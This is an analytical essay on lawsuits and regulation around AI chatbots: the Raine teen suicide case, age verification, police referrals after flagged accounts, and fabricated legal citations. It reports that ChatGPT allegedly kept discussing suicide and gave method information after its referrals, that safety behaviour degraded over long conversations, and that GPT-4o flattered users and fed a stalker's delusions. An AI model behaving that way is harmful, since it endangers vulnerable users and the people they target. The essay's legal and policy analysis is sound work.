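A referral is hard to place in the engineers' ranking. Building software that recognizes a crisis and responds to it is a design decision, but the response is text, such as the number for the American suicide and crisis line, 988, and it protects only a user who acts on it. Driver monitoring is hard to place for the same reason, and it becomes a guard only when the car acts if the driver ignores the alerts.

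By this standard, the referrals were mostly warnings, since a referral doesn't guard against a harmful answer that comes with it. According to the parents, ChatGPT kept talking about suicide after giving the referrals, and sometimes gave Adam the information he had asked for along with an offer to keep chatting.

The number also supports the parents' case, because if ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, it detected the danger more than 100 times. Someone who hasn't called a hotline after the fiftieth suggestion is unlikely to call after the fifty-first, so at some point the company can learn more from the repeated warnings than the user can.

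Referrals still have some use, because some people surely do call and a short message barely inconveniences other users. But relying on them is a problem when the same user keeps coming back.

The protection could also weaken. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. People in distress are more likely than most to have very long conversations, so the protection may be weakest for the users who need it most.

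The parents also cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers gave it a single question, but only 73.5% in a later test that used conversations with several turns. Length may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI had also picked difficult conversations for the later test. Still, a company that tests only single questions will learn little about how its model behaves in long conversations.

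The parents accuse OpenAI of hiding the problem, but the blog post doesn't quite show this. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakness "over time", which could mean before or after April 2025. Its internal emails and test results should show which, and the parents' lawyers can demand them.

Some later plaintiffs base a claim on the referrals, or could. The complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), another California case, includes a count of negligent undertaking, a doctrine that generally applies to someone who takes on the job of protecting another person and does it carelessly. A company that programs its chatbot to respond to suicidal users has arguably taken on that job, although a court might worry that such a rule would reward companies that don't try at all.

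### What a safer chatbot might do

The Raines say that OpenAI could have ended or redirected the conversations, or sent them to people for review. They also criticize ChatGPT's flattery and simulated empathy. Each change they suggest could help some users and hurt others.

Ending the conversation is the simplest option. It would have stopped the harmful replies, but it could also abandon someone in crisis and confirm their belief that nobody will listen. The user might switch to a less careful chatbot, or learn never to mention suicide again. These risks are a reasonable argument for the 2024 instruction to stay in the conversation, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

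A narrower design would refuse to give information about methods or any help with planning, however long the conversation gets and whatever reason the user offers, but would keep talking and steer the person toward help. This is probably the closest equivalent in the case to Goodrich's stronger bead. It would inconvenience some novelists and researchers, who can find other sources. OpenAI might reply that it was already trying to build this and that the technology isn't reliable enough. That would be a serious answer if it were true in 2025, but the company would then have to explain why it offered teenagers unlimited conversations when it couldn't rely on the safeguard.

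Passing cases to human reviewers is harder at scale. Suppose, with made-up accuracy figures, that software catches 90% of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week and wrongly flags 1% of the other users. It would flag 1.08 million people who are at risk and about 8 million who are not, so about one flagged user in eight would be at risk. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged user, OpenAI would need roughly 38,000 full-time reviewers.

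The harm from the 8 million false alarms depends on the response to each one. Showing a hotline number to someone who is writing a sad song does no harm. Sending the police to that person's home could do a lot of harm, as could telling an abusive parent what a teenager has confided. People who know that a chatbot might report them may also stop being honest with it.

But a company doesn't have to treat every flag alike. It could show a phone number after one ambiguous message and save human review for users with many strong signs over several weeks. That group would be far smaller, and by his parents' account Adam would have been in it months before he died. Base rates are therefore a poor argument for doing nothing after 377 flags, though they are a good argument against calling the police on every flagged user.

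Reducing flattery is the least controversial change. The model shouldn't turn cold, because a warm tone may keep a distressed person talking long enough to accept help. It can acknowledge that someone is in pain without agreeing that the pain makes suicide reasonable. The parents quote an admission by OpenAI that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was explaining an update that it released, and then withdrew, about two weeks after Adam's death, so the admission is weaker evidence than it looks.

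There isn't much good evidence on which chatbot responses help suicidal people most, and in California that uncertainty may hurt OpenAI. Under the state's version of the risk-utility test, once the plaintiffs show that the design contributed to the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI would have to show that a stricter ChatGPT would do more harm than good, and it has far more data on the question than anyone else.

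### Whether a chatbot is a product

This doctrine applies only if ChatGPT is a product. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in court filings. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims fail, because strict liability makes even careful sellers pay for defective products.

Courts have long treated ideas differently from the objects that contain them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the contents of the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as a technical tool, and suggested that faulty software might be treated like the charts. ChatGPT resembles both, because it explains ideas as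 a book does but is also software that responds to its user.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as a distinction between the chatbot's architecture and the "expressiveness of individual messages".

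The distinction works for a missing age check or a memory feature that is on by default. It is less clear for a chatbot's replies, because the design consists largely of training that makes some replies more likely than others. The parents in *Raine* object both to the words Adam received and to the training that produced them. A court could reasonably see this as a challenge to the design, but it would have to read the messages to decide.

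*Garcia* never went to trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it doesn't bind California judges.

Earlier decisions differ on whether social media platforms are products, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. In 2023 a California state judge held that the platforms were not products for strict liability, but allowed negligence claims. A month later a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms' features one at a time and found that some could count as products.

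The Raines have also pleaded negligence, so they could lose on strict product liability and still win the case. They would then have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which may not be much harder given the records they describe.

### Speech and Section 230

Character Technologies had asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, arguing that the First Amendment protects companies from liability for harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

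In California, OpenAI can cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide while listening to Ozzy Osbourne sued the singer and the record company and lost on free speech grounds. But the court contrasted the record with a live radio broadcast that had urged particular listeners to act. ChatGPT's replies to Adam look more like the broadcast than the record, because OpenAI's software wrote each one for a single boy who had described his state of mind.

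Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) is a separate defense. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a forum isn't liable for what its members post. This defense is harder for OpenAI to use because its own model wrote the replies, though users' prompts shape them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the defense as unlikely to succeed.

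A recent social media appeal may also make Section 230 less useful for avoiding a trial. *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) dismissed Meta's early appeal against a judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. Defendants in federal courts on the West Coast may therefore have to defend the whole case before they can appeal such a refusal. *Raine* is in state court, which has its own rules on early appeals.

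### Causation

OpenAI's strongest defense may be about causation rather than its terms of use. Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, according to the company, and nobody can know for certain whether he would have died without it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. California allows an exception if the defendant caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the suicidal impulse.

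Adam's parents say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. This could mean that ChatGPT made him worse, as they argue, or that he was getting worse for other reasons and wrote more as a result. The specific replies are better evidence. If ChatGPT gave him practical help, or talked him out of a step that might have led his family to intervene, a jury could find that it contributed to his death even though he was already ill.

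Prior illness also doesn't excuse a company that had reason to expect ill users. OpenAI itself counted 1.2 million users at risk each week, and a product that is safe only for people who were never at risk gives them little protection.

### Arguments for and against product liability

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey is a prominent supporter of applying product liability to AI. Her *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) draws on the regulation of medical products, where lawsuits can reveal information about injuries that regulators can use to set better rules. *Raine* has already revealed information of this kind, since the public would probably know very little about Adam's conversations if his parents hadn't sued.

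Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are more protective of chatbots in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They are inclined to think the First Amendment covers AI output, mainly because users have a right to hear it and to use it in their own speech. Liability that made companies wary of every dark subject would limit what those users could hear, including people who ask about suicide because they are grieving, studying or trying to help a friend.

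In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that counselors who aren't therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help. The case concerned a young man who died by suicide after pastors had counseled him. OpenAI could make the same argument, since many people who talk to ChatGPT at night have nobody else to talk to. But the pastors gave free help to people they knew, and nobody accused them of discussing suicide methods.

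The speech objection is strongest against claims about tone or ideas, where a jury would be deciding what a chatbot may say about death. It is much weaker against a claim that a company ignored hundreds of flags, or let its chatbot stop refusing after a long conversation. A judge could allow the second kind of claim to proceed and be strict with the first, which would still leave companies free to build a chatbot that talks about suicide.

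### The coordinated cases

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California combined *Raine* with eleven other suits in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The February order paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over.

By December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. He does not appear to have ruled on the misuse defense. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge in a related murder-suicide case refused to wait for the state proceeding. That decision didn't address whether OpenAI was liable.

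One of the newest California suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone after Mathias wrote about suicide. OpenAI had added parental controls and other protections between the two deaths. If the allegations are accurate, those changes didn't fix the problem, and OpenAI will find it harder to call such use unforeseeable than it did in Adam's case.

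### The states' suits

State attorneys general have taken a different legal approach. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly under the state's law on deceptive and unfair business practices. Rinkerman (2026) notes that the same office was conducting a criminal investigation. Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas followed later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

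Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect.

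A user's misuse matters little in a deception case, since a state has to show that OpenAI misled people and can do so without proving that any particular user followed the rules. OpenAI's written instructions could still help its defence, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding its chatbot's mistakes if it publicly admits them. But parents can't learn from a disclaimer about accuracy that the safeguards may weaken after a few hundred messages.

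## Age limits and banned uses: how chatbot companies enforce their usage policies

A rule in a usage policy protects people only if the company can detect violations and acts on them. Stating in the terms that ChatGPT users must be at least 13 does neither. During 2025 and 2026, partly under pressure from lawsuits like the Raines', chatbot companies began to put more effort into enforcing their rules. How well enforcement works depends a lot on how much a company knows about its users, which is why many people dislike it.

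### Checking a user's age

OpenAI now uses four methods, each more intrusive than the one before.

| Method | What the user does | How a minor gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated minimum age | Nothing | Ignores it | Almost none |
| Self-declared birthday | Types a date | Types an earlier year | Almost none |
| Age prediction | Nothing, since software estimates age from behavior | Happens to look like an adult | The company profiles everyone and misjudges some adults |
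| Identity check | Takes a selfie or uploads an ID | Borrows an adult's ID or face | Another company handles faces and documents |

Asking for a birthday stops children who are honest, or who don't realize what the question is for. Age prediction is meant to catch the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, which accompanied the rollout in January 2026, lists some of the signals the company's software uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is active, usage patterns and the age the user gave. Conversation topics can count too, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

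Since August 2026, under the policy in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the software estimates to be under 18, gets a version of ChatGPT with stricter limits on sensitive content and more parental controls. Adults placed in this version by mistake can leave it by submitting a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company.

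The strongest check therefore applies mostly to adults. A 15-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult normally has no reason to contact Persona. The software also estimates whether someone is under 18, not under 13, so a ten-year-old correctly classified as a minor apparently gets the teen version, even though OpenAI's terms bar ten-year-olds from using ChatGPT.

### What a 12% error rate means

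OpenAI admits on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate there. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the system misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would be using the adult version.

The miss rate could be higher among children who lie about their age. If half of all minors gave their real age and the system classified all of them correctly, an overall miss rate of 12% would mean that it missed 24% of the rest.

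The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users a week and the software takes a hypothetical 5% of them for minors, 45 million adults would be in the teen version, making up about a third of its users.

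OpenAI could catch more minors by having its software classify people as under 18 on weaker evidence. If this halved the number of missed minors to 6 million but doubled the number of misclassified adults to 90 million, the software would misclassify 7.5 more adults for each additional minor it caught.

That might still be a good trade, because a misjudged adult keeps the account and loses only some features and content. The trade gets worse if all the misjudged adults want the restrictions lifted, since Persona would then have to check 90 million faces or IDs. The value of catching another minor also depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotic content, and people inside the company worried that minors would get into it, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI's advisory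 board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

Outside testers got worse results than the 12% figure suggests. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, registered test accounts as belonging to adults and used them over many days. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026 reports that none of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. A researcher's account may not look much like a real teenager's, since the software considers things like the time of day, but estimating age should be pretty easy when a user writes "I'm 13."

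Teenagers who are correctly classified may still get little protection. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the teen version failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that its testers considered warranted. Testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. Parents were alerted only about accounts with weeks of such conversations. Waiting for a pattern makes sense when a message is ambiguous, but not when a teenager has said outright that she is thinking about suicide.

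### Character.AI closes the chat

Character.AI, the app in the *Garcia* case, first tried an approach similar to OpenAI's, giving users under 18 a separate, more restrictive model and offering their parents monitoring tools. A couple of months later, it announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its characters starting November 25, 2025. Minors could still use the app to make stories and videos, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*.

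Safety engineers would recognize this as removing the hazard, since a chatbot can't encourage a 14-year-old's despair if it doesn't chat with 14-year-olds. But the company removed the hazard only for users it identifies as minors, so the measure still depends on the age check.

### Privacy and access

OpenAI called ID checks a worthwhile "privacy compromise for adults," as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. It has tried to limit the compromise by receiving only a date of birth or an estimated age from Persona, which deletes the selfie or ID within seven days.

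Users have to take this on trust. They also can't easily keep both their documents and their habits private. An adult who objects to OpenAI guessing their age from their behavior can stop it by verifying their age with Persona, if their account is eligible, but that means disclosing other personal information.

Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, argues that keeping minors away from chatbots restricts their freedom of expression and cuts them off from useful tools. It prefers a modified chatbot for teenagers to a ban. It adds that a ban takes pressure off the companies, which can leave the product as it is as long as children aren't allowed to use it.

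Modifying a chatbot helps only if the changes work, and the October test results for ChatGPT aren't encouraging. Banning one feature also takes less away from teenagers than banning the whole product, since a 15-year-old who loses role-play with an invented boyfriend can still get help with algebra. The access objection is more serious when a law requires a parent's consent, because some teenagers want to ask a chatbot about things they can't safely ask their parents.

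A company can avoid some of this conflict by making the ordinary product safer. A rule against helping users plan a suicide makes sense at any age, so the company can apply it without checking anyone's ID. Age checks are better suited to things acceptable for adults but not for children, such as erotica.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for something like a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. When the user is a minor, operators must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, suggest a break every three hours and prevent the chatbot from engaging in sexual conduct.

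The duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. This is a weakness, because a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. According to Bernard and Hendrix, however, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 object that the company hasn't taken proper steps to find out which of its users are children, and that the age ratings it gave its app are part of a false picture of safety.

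Later proposals would rely less on what the company knows. Public Knowledge describes a New York bill, S 5668, that would require age verification and a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion chatbot. Companies that skipped the safety measures would be strictly liable if the minor was then harmed. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Its definition of a chatbot is so broad that, in Public Knowledge's reading, the bill would bar minors from nearly all chatbots.

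Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar problem. It would have let companies offer chatbots to minors only if they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in harmful conversations. No company can currently ensure that, so the bill might have worked as a ban, and Newsom objected to it for roughly that reason.

### From a flag to a phone call

Companies enforce their bans on violence, harassment and other uses through a series of steps. The details vary, but it generally goes like this:

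1. Classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of a banned use, scan the conversations.
2. The chatbot refuses the request or steers the conversation elsewhere.
3. Human reviewers read the conversations that look most serious.
4. The company warns the user, suspends the account or bans it. The user may be able to appeal.
5. In a few cases, the company reports the user to the police or another authority.

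The steps protect different people. A refusal withholds one answer, while a ban withholds the whole product, as a lockout does with an inattentive driver. Neither does much to protect someone the user can hurt without a chatbot's help, so that person's protection depends on the last step.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

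O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to involve the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police, because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

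The people suing OpenAI dispute this account of the review. They claim that two employees who read the conversations thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia, which has also sued, alleges that the company's leadership rejected the recommendation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these claims, and the public can't judge them because OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations and is trying to keep them sealed.

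OpenAI's ban failed because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The company had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it found the account only after the shooter's name became public. A banned ChatGPT user needs little more than another email address to return, much as George McGee got around Tesla's lockout by shifting into park. Checking everyone's ID at sign-up would make bans much harder to evade, but hundreds of millions of people would have to identify themselves to keep a small number of banned users from returning.

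O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for calling the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June to them.

OpenAI had been making these changes over "several months", so the work seems to have begun before the shooting. The company could then have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence. There would have been far fewer of these than total users, and the worst cases had already worried a reviewer. Canada's AI minister later asked OpenAI to do something similar by re-examining a year of flagged messages, and Sam Altman told him that the work was already underway, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

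### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 suits in federal court in California over the shooting. It first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It now argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, even when they know about the danger. The main exception is for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for Van Rootselaar. According to McIntyre, OpenAI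 replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

This is a strong legal argument, though it doesn't explain why the difference should matter to the person in danger. A better reason for the distinction is that a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript from a stranger who may be writing fiction. But the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's reviewers did make a judgment. If they prove it, the company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have told a threat from a story.

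The First Amendment argument looks weaker here than in *Raine* because requiring a company to call the police doesn't restrict what its chatbot may say. The requirement could make users more careful about what they write, but that is mainly a privacy problem.

British Columbia claims that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting. It may be right, but a call was not enough in *Tarasoff*. The therapist called the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then released him. He later killed a young woman whom nobody had warned.

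### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman, under the name Jane Doe, sued OpenAI for letting her former boyfriend keep using ChatGPT while he stalked her. The only detailed account is the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC. Doe didn't have access to his conversations with ChatGPT, but he copied her on his emails with OpenAI, so some of the story should be easy to check.

According to Doe, GPT-4o encouraged the man's delusions that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. He also used it to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, including one that gave her an integrity score of 26%, and sent such reports to her family and colleagues.

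On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated the user's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day and said it would consider no more. The next day it restored the account and apologized for the mistake. He then sent the safety team a link to one of the reports on Doe, with her name in the title, and told them in another email that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he couldn't read them. OpenAI replied to his complaints by explaining how to log in.

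Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on November 13. She named the man, called him her stalker and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. OpenAI answered that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she never heard from it again. His messages became death threats. In January 2026 police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

Doe's main claim is negligent entrustment, which traditionally makes someone liable for lending a car, for example, to an obviously drunk friend who was likely to use it dangerously. The claim suits a chatbot in one way, because the company that hosts it can withdraw access at any moment, which the owner of a lent car can't do. But OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and a court might decide that giving someone access to a service isn't the same as handing over a dangerous object.

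The August flag is weaker evidence than it sounds. It was for weapons, not stalking, and OpenAI may have been right to reverse it. The man was writing obsessively about suffocation, which a classifier might well mistake for something more sinister. Doe's lawyers also suggest that the account already contained conversations with titles like "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer restored it, but the screenshot of those titles is from late September, four weeks after the review.

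The case based on the November email is much stronger. The victim had emailed OpenAI the man's name and a description of what he was doing, most of which the usage policy banned, so the company didn't need a classifier to detect it. If someone had looked at his account and suspended it, the worst outcome would have been an angry customer. If her report is accurate, OpenAI failed at ordinary customer service as much as at AI safety.

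### The Florida State shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one of the victims killed is suing OpenAI. She alleges that the suspect, a student, asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest, and she argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone "to prevent a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists negligent entrustment among her claims.

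OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360. It argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans. That is right if we consider only his question about when the student union was busy, since a student might ask the same thing to plan lunch. The argument would be weaker if the rest of his conversations made the question look suspicious. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense, and the widow has answered that the First Amendment can't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

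This case and Doe's show how much depends on what the company had been told. No sensible rule would require OpenAI to call the police because a user asked about lunchtime crowds. Ignoring a named victim's report about a named user is much harder to defend, and Tumbler Ridge falls somewhere between the two.

### What knowledge does to the duty

Records of misuse matter more in these cases than in design claims, where they are only supporting evidence. A negligent entrustment case depends mainly on what the company knew or should have known about the particular user. A claim that the company should have warned the police also requires knowledge, but that may not be enough, because the plaintiff must still show that the company had a duty to warn.

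As with Tesla's strikeout log, this gives companies a reason not to monitor their users. Courts can give credit to companies that act on what they find. They can also ask what a reasonable company would have detected, so that a company can't benefit from choosing not to look. Legislators can also require all companies to look, as California did for suicidal users of companion chatbots.

Lawmakers have mostly not decided what a company must do when it detects alarming behavior by a chatbot user of any age. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots doesn't settle this question. Partly for this reason, Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to bring chatbots under a new online harms law. Until there is a rule, each company sets its own threshold for calling the police and can change it without telling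 anyone.

### What monitoring costs

A low threshold would send the police to a lot of harmless people. If one in 100,000 of a billion weekly users wrote something as alarming as whatever Van Rootselaar wrote, that would be 10,000 people a week. If one in 1,000 of them would go on to attack someone, the police would have to look into 999 others to find each attacker. These numbers are invented, but real attackers are rare enough that any realistic numbers would give a similar result.

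As with suicide flags, the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Quietly checking whether someone owns guns does much less harm than sending armed officers to their door.

Companies could take a step between banning a user and reporting them to the police. Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police. People with relevant training and no stake in the company's reputation would then make the decision, but one more group of strangers would be reading the chats. OpenAI could minimize this by sending them only the cases its own reviewers already consider serious.

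O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, but her letter includes no figures for bans or referrals, so nobody outside the company can tell how many users its threshold catches.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures depend on the model running on the company's computers. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer then has no logs of those conversations, cannot run classifiers on them and has no accounts to ban.

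When people can download a model and run it themselves, the license is all that remains of the usage policy. Meta attached a list of banned uses to its Llama models, while other developers use standard licenses such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which don't restrict uses. A developer could in theory sue someone who breaks the license, but it would first have to find out about the violation, and a stalker who generates fake psychological reports on a laptop is unlikely to reveal their source.

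A developer can still train the model to refuse certain requests or leave dangerous material out of its training data. Users can often undo the refusals with further training, so refusals are more like the blade guards Wilson Hood removed than Goodrich's stronger bead. Leaving material out is harder to reverse, though someone who has the material can train the model on it. Unlike Tesla, which could update the software in 2 million cars, the developer can't change the copies that people already have.

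Public Knowledge argues that developers of such models shouldn't be liable. It objects to the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would make a developer prove that it used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. It says large companies could afford the lawsuits, but small teams would stop publishing models. It would rather place liability on the businesses that adapt a model and offer it to the public.

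That works when there is such a business, because it can keep logs and ban people as OpenAI does. It doesn't help when someone downloads a model for private use. The developer is then in roughly the same position as Goodrich was with its tires. It can't watch individual users, but it can predict what some of them will do, and it has to make its safety decisions before it releases the product.

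## Invented court citations: professionals who were told to check

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up, and federal judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's explanation in *Mata v. Avianca* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports the filing's arguments.

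Lawyers are probably the best test of how well an instruction to verify every answer can work. They have years of training in looking up sources and a professional duty to do it. Chatbots display warnings about mistakes, and a court can fine or suspend lawyers who don't check.

### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings, mostly fake citations. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

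Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

The number of cases may have peaked. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers are also using AI more, so if the decline is real, the error rate has fallen faster than the number of cases.

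But some of the decline could disappear. By those quarterly figures, 944 decisions date from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of only 712 in late December. Charlotin has apparently found more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will probably find more from recent months.

None of these numbers is an error rate. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many correct filings lawyers have prepared with AI, or how many fakes have escaped notice. If American lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings in 2026, the 361 cases would amount to about one in 2,800, or one in 28,000 if they made ten million.

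Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may well be right, and most lawyers who use AI may check its work properly. The cases are still useful because they show how people who know the rule come to break it.

### The lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee

Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger and led training there. In January 2026 he filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what courts had decided.

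Rollo's firm had done most of what a firm can do with written instructions. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and that more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Rollo used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool he was testing for the firm, to help draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself.

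The day after the other side pointed out the errors, Rollo filed a corrected brief, but he had mostly just removed the quotation marks and kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited a case for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others), but the case was about the use of company money for personal benefit (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

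Judge Will held that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She spared the firm because of its policy and training. She saw no point in sending Rollo to another course, since he had already taken several. The outcome seems fair, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes more training will solve the problem.

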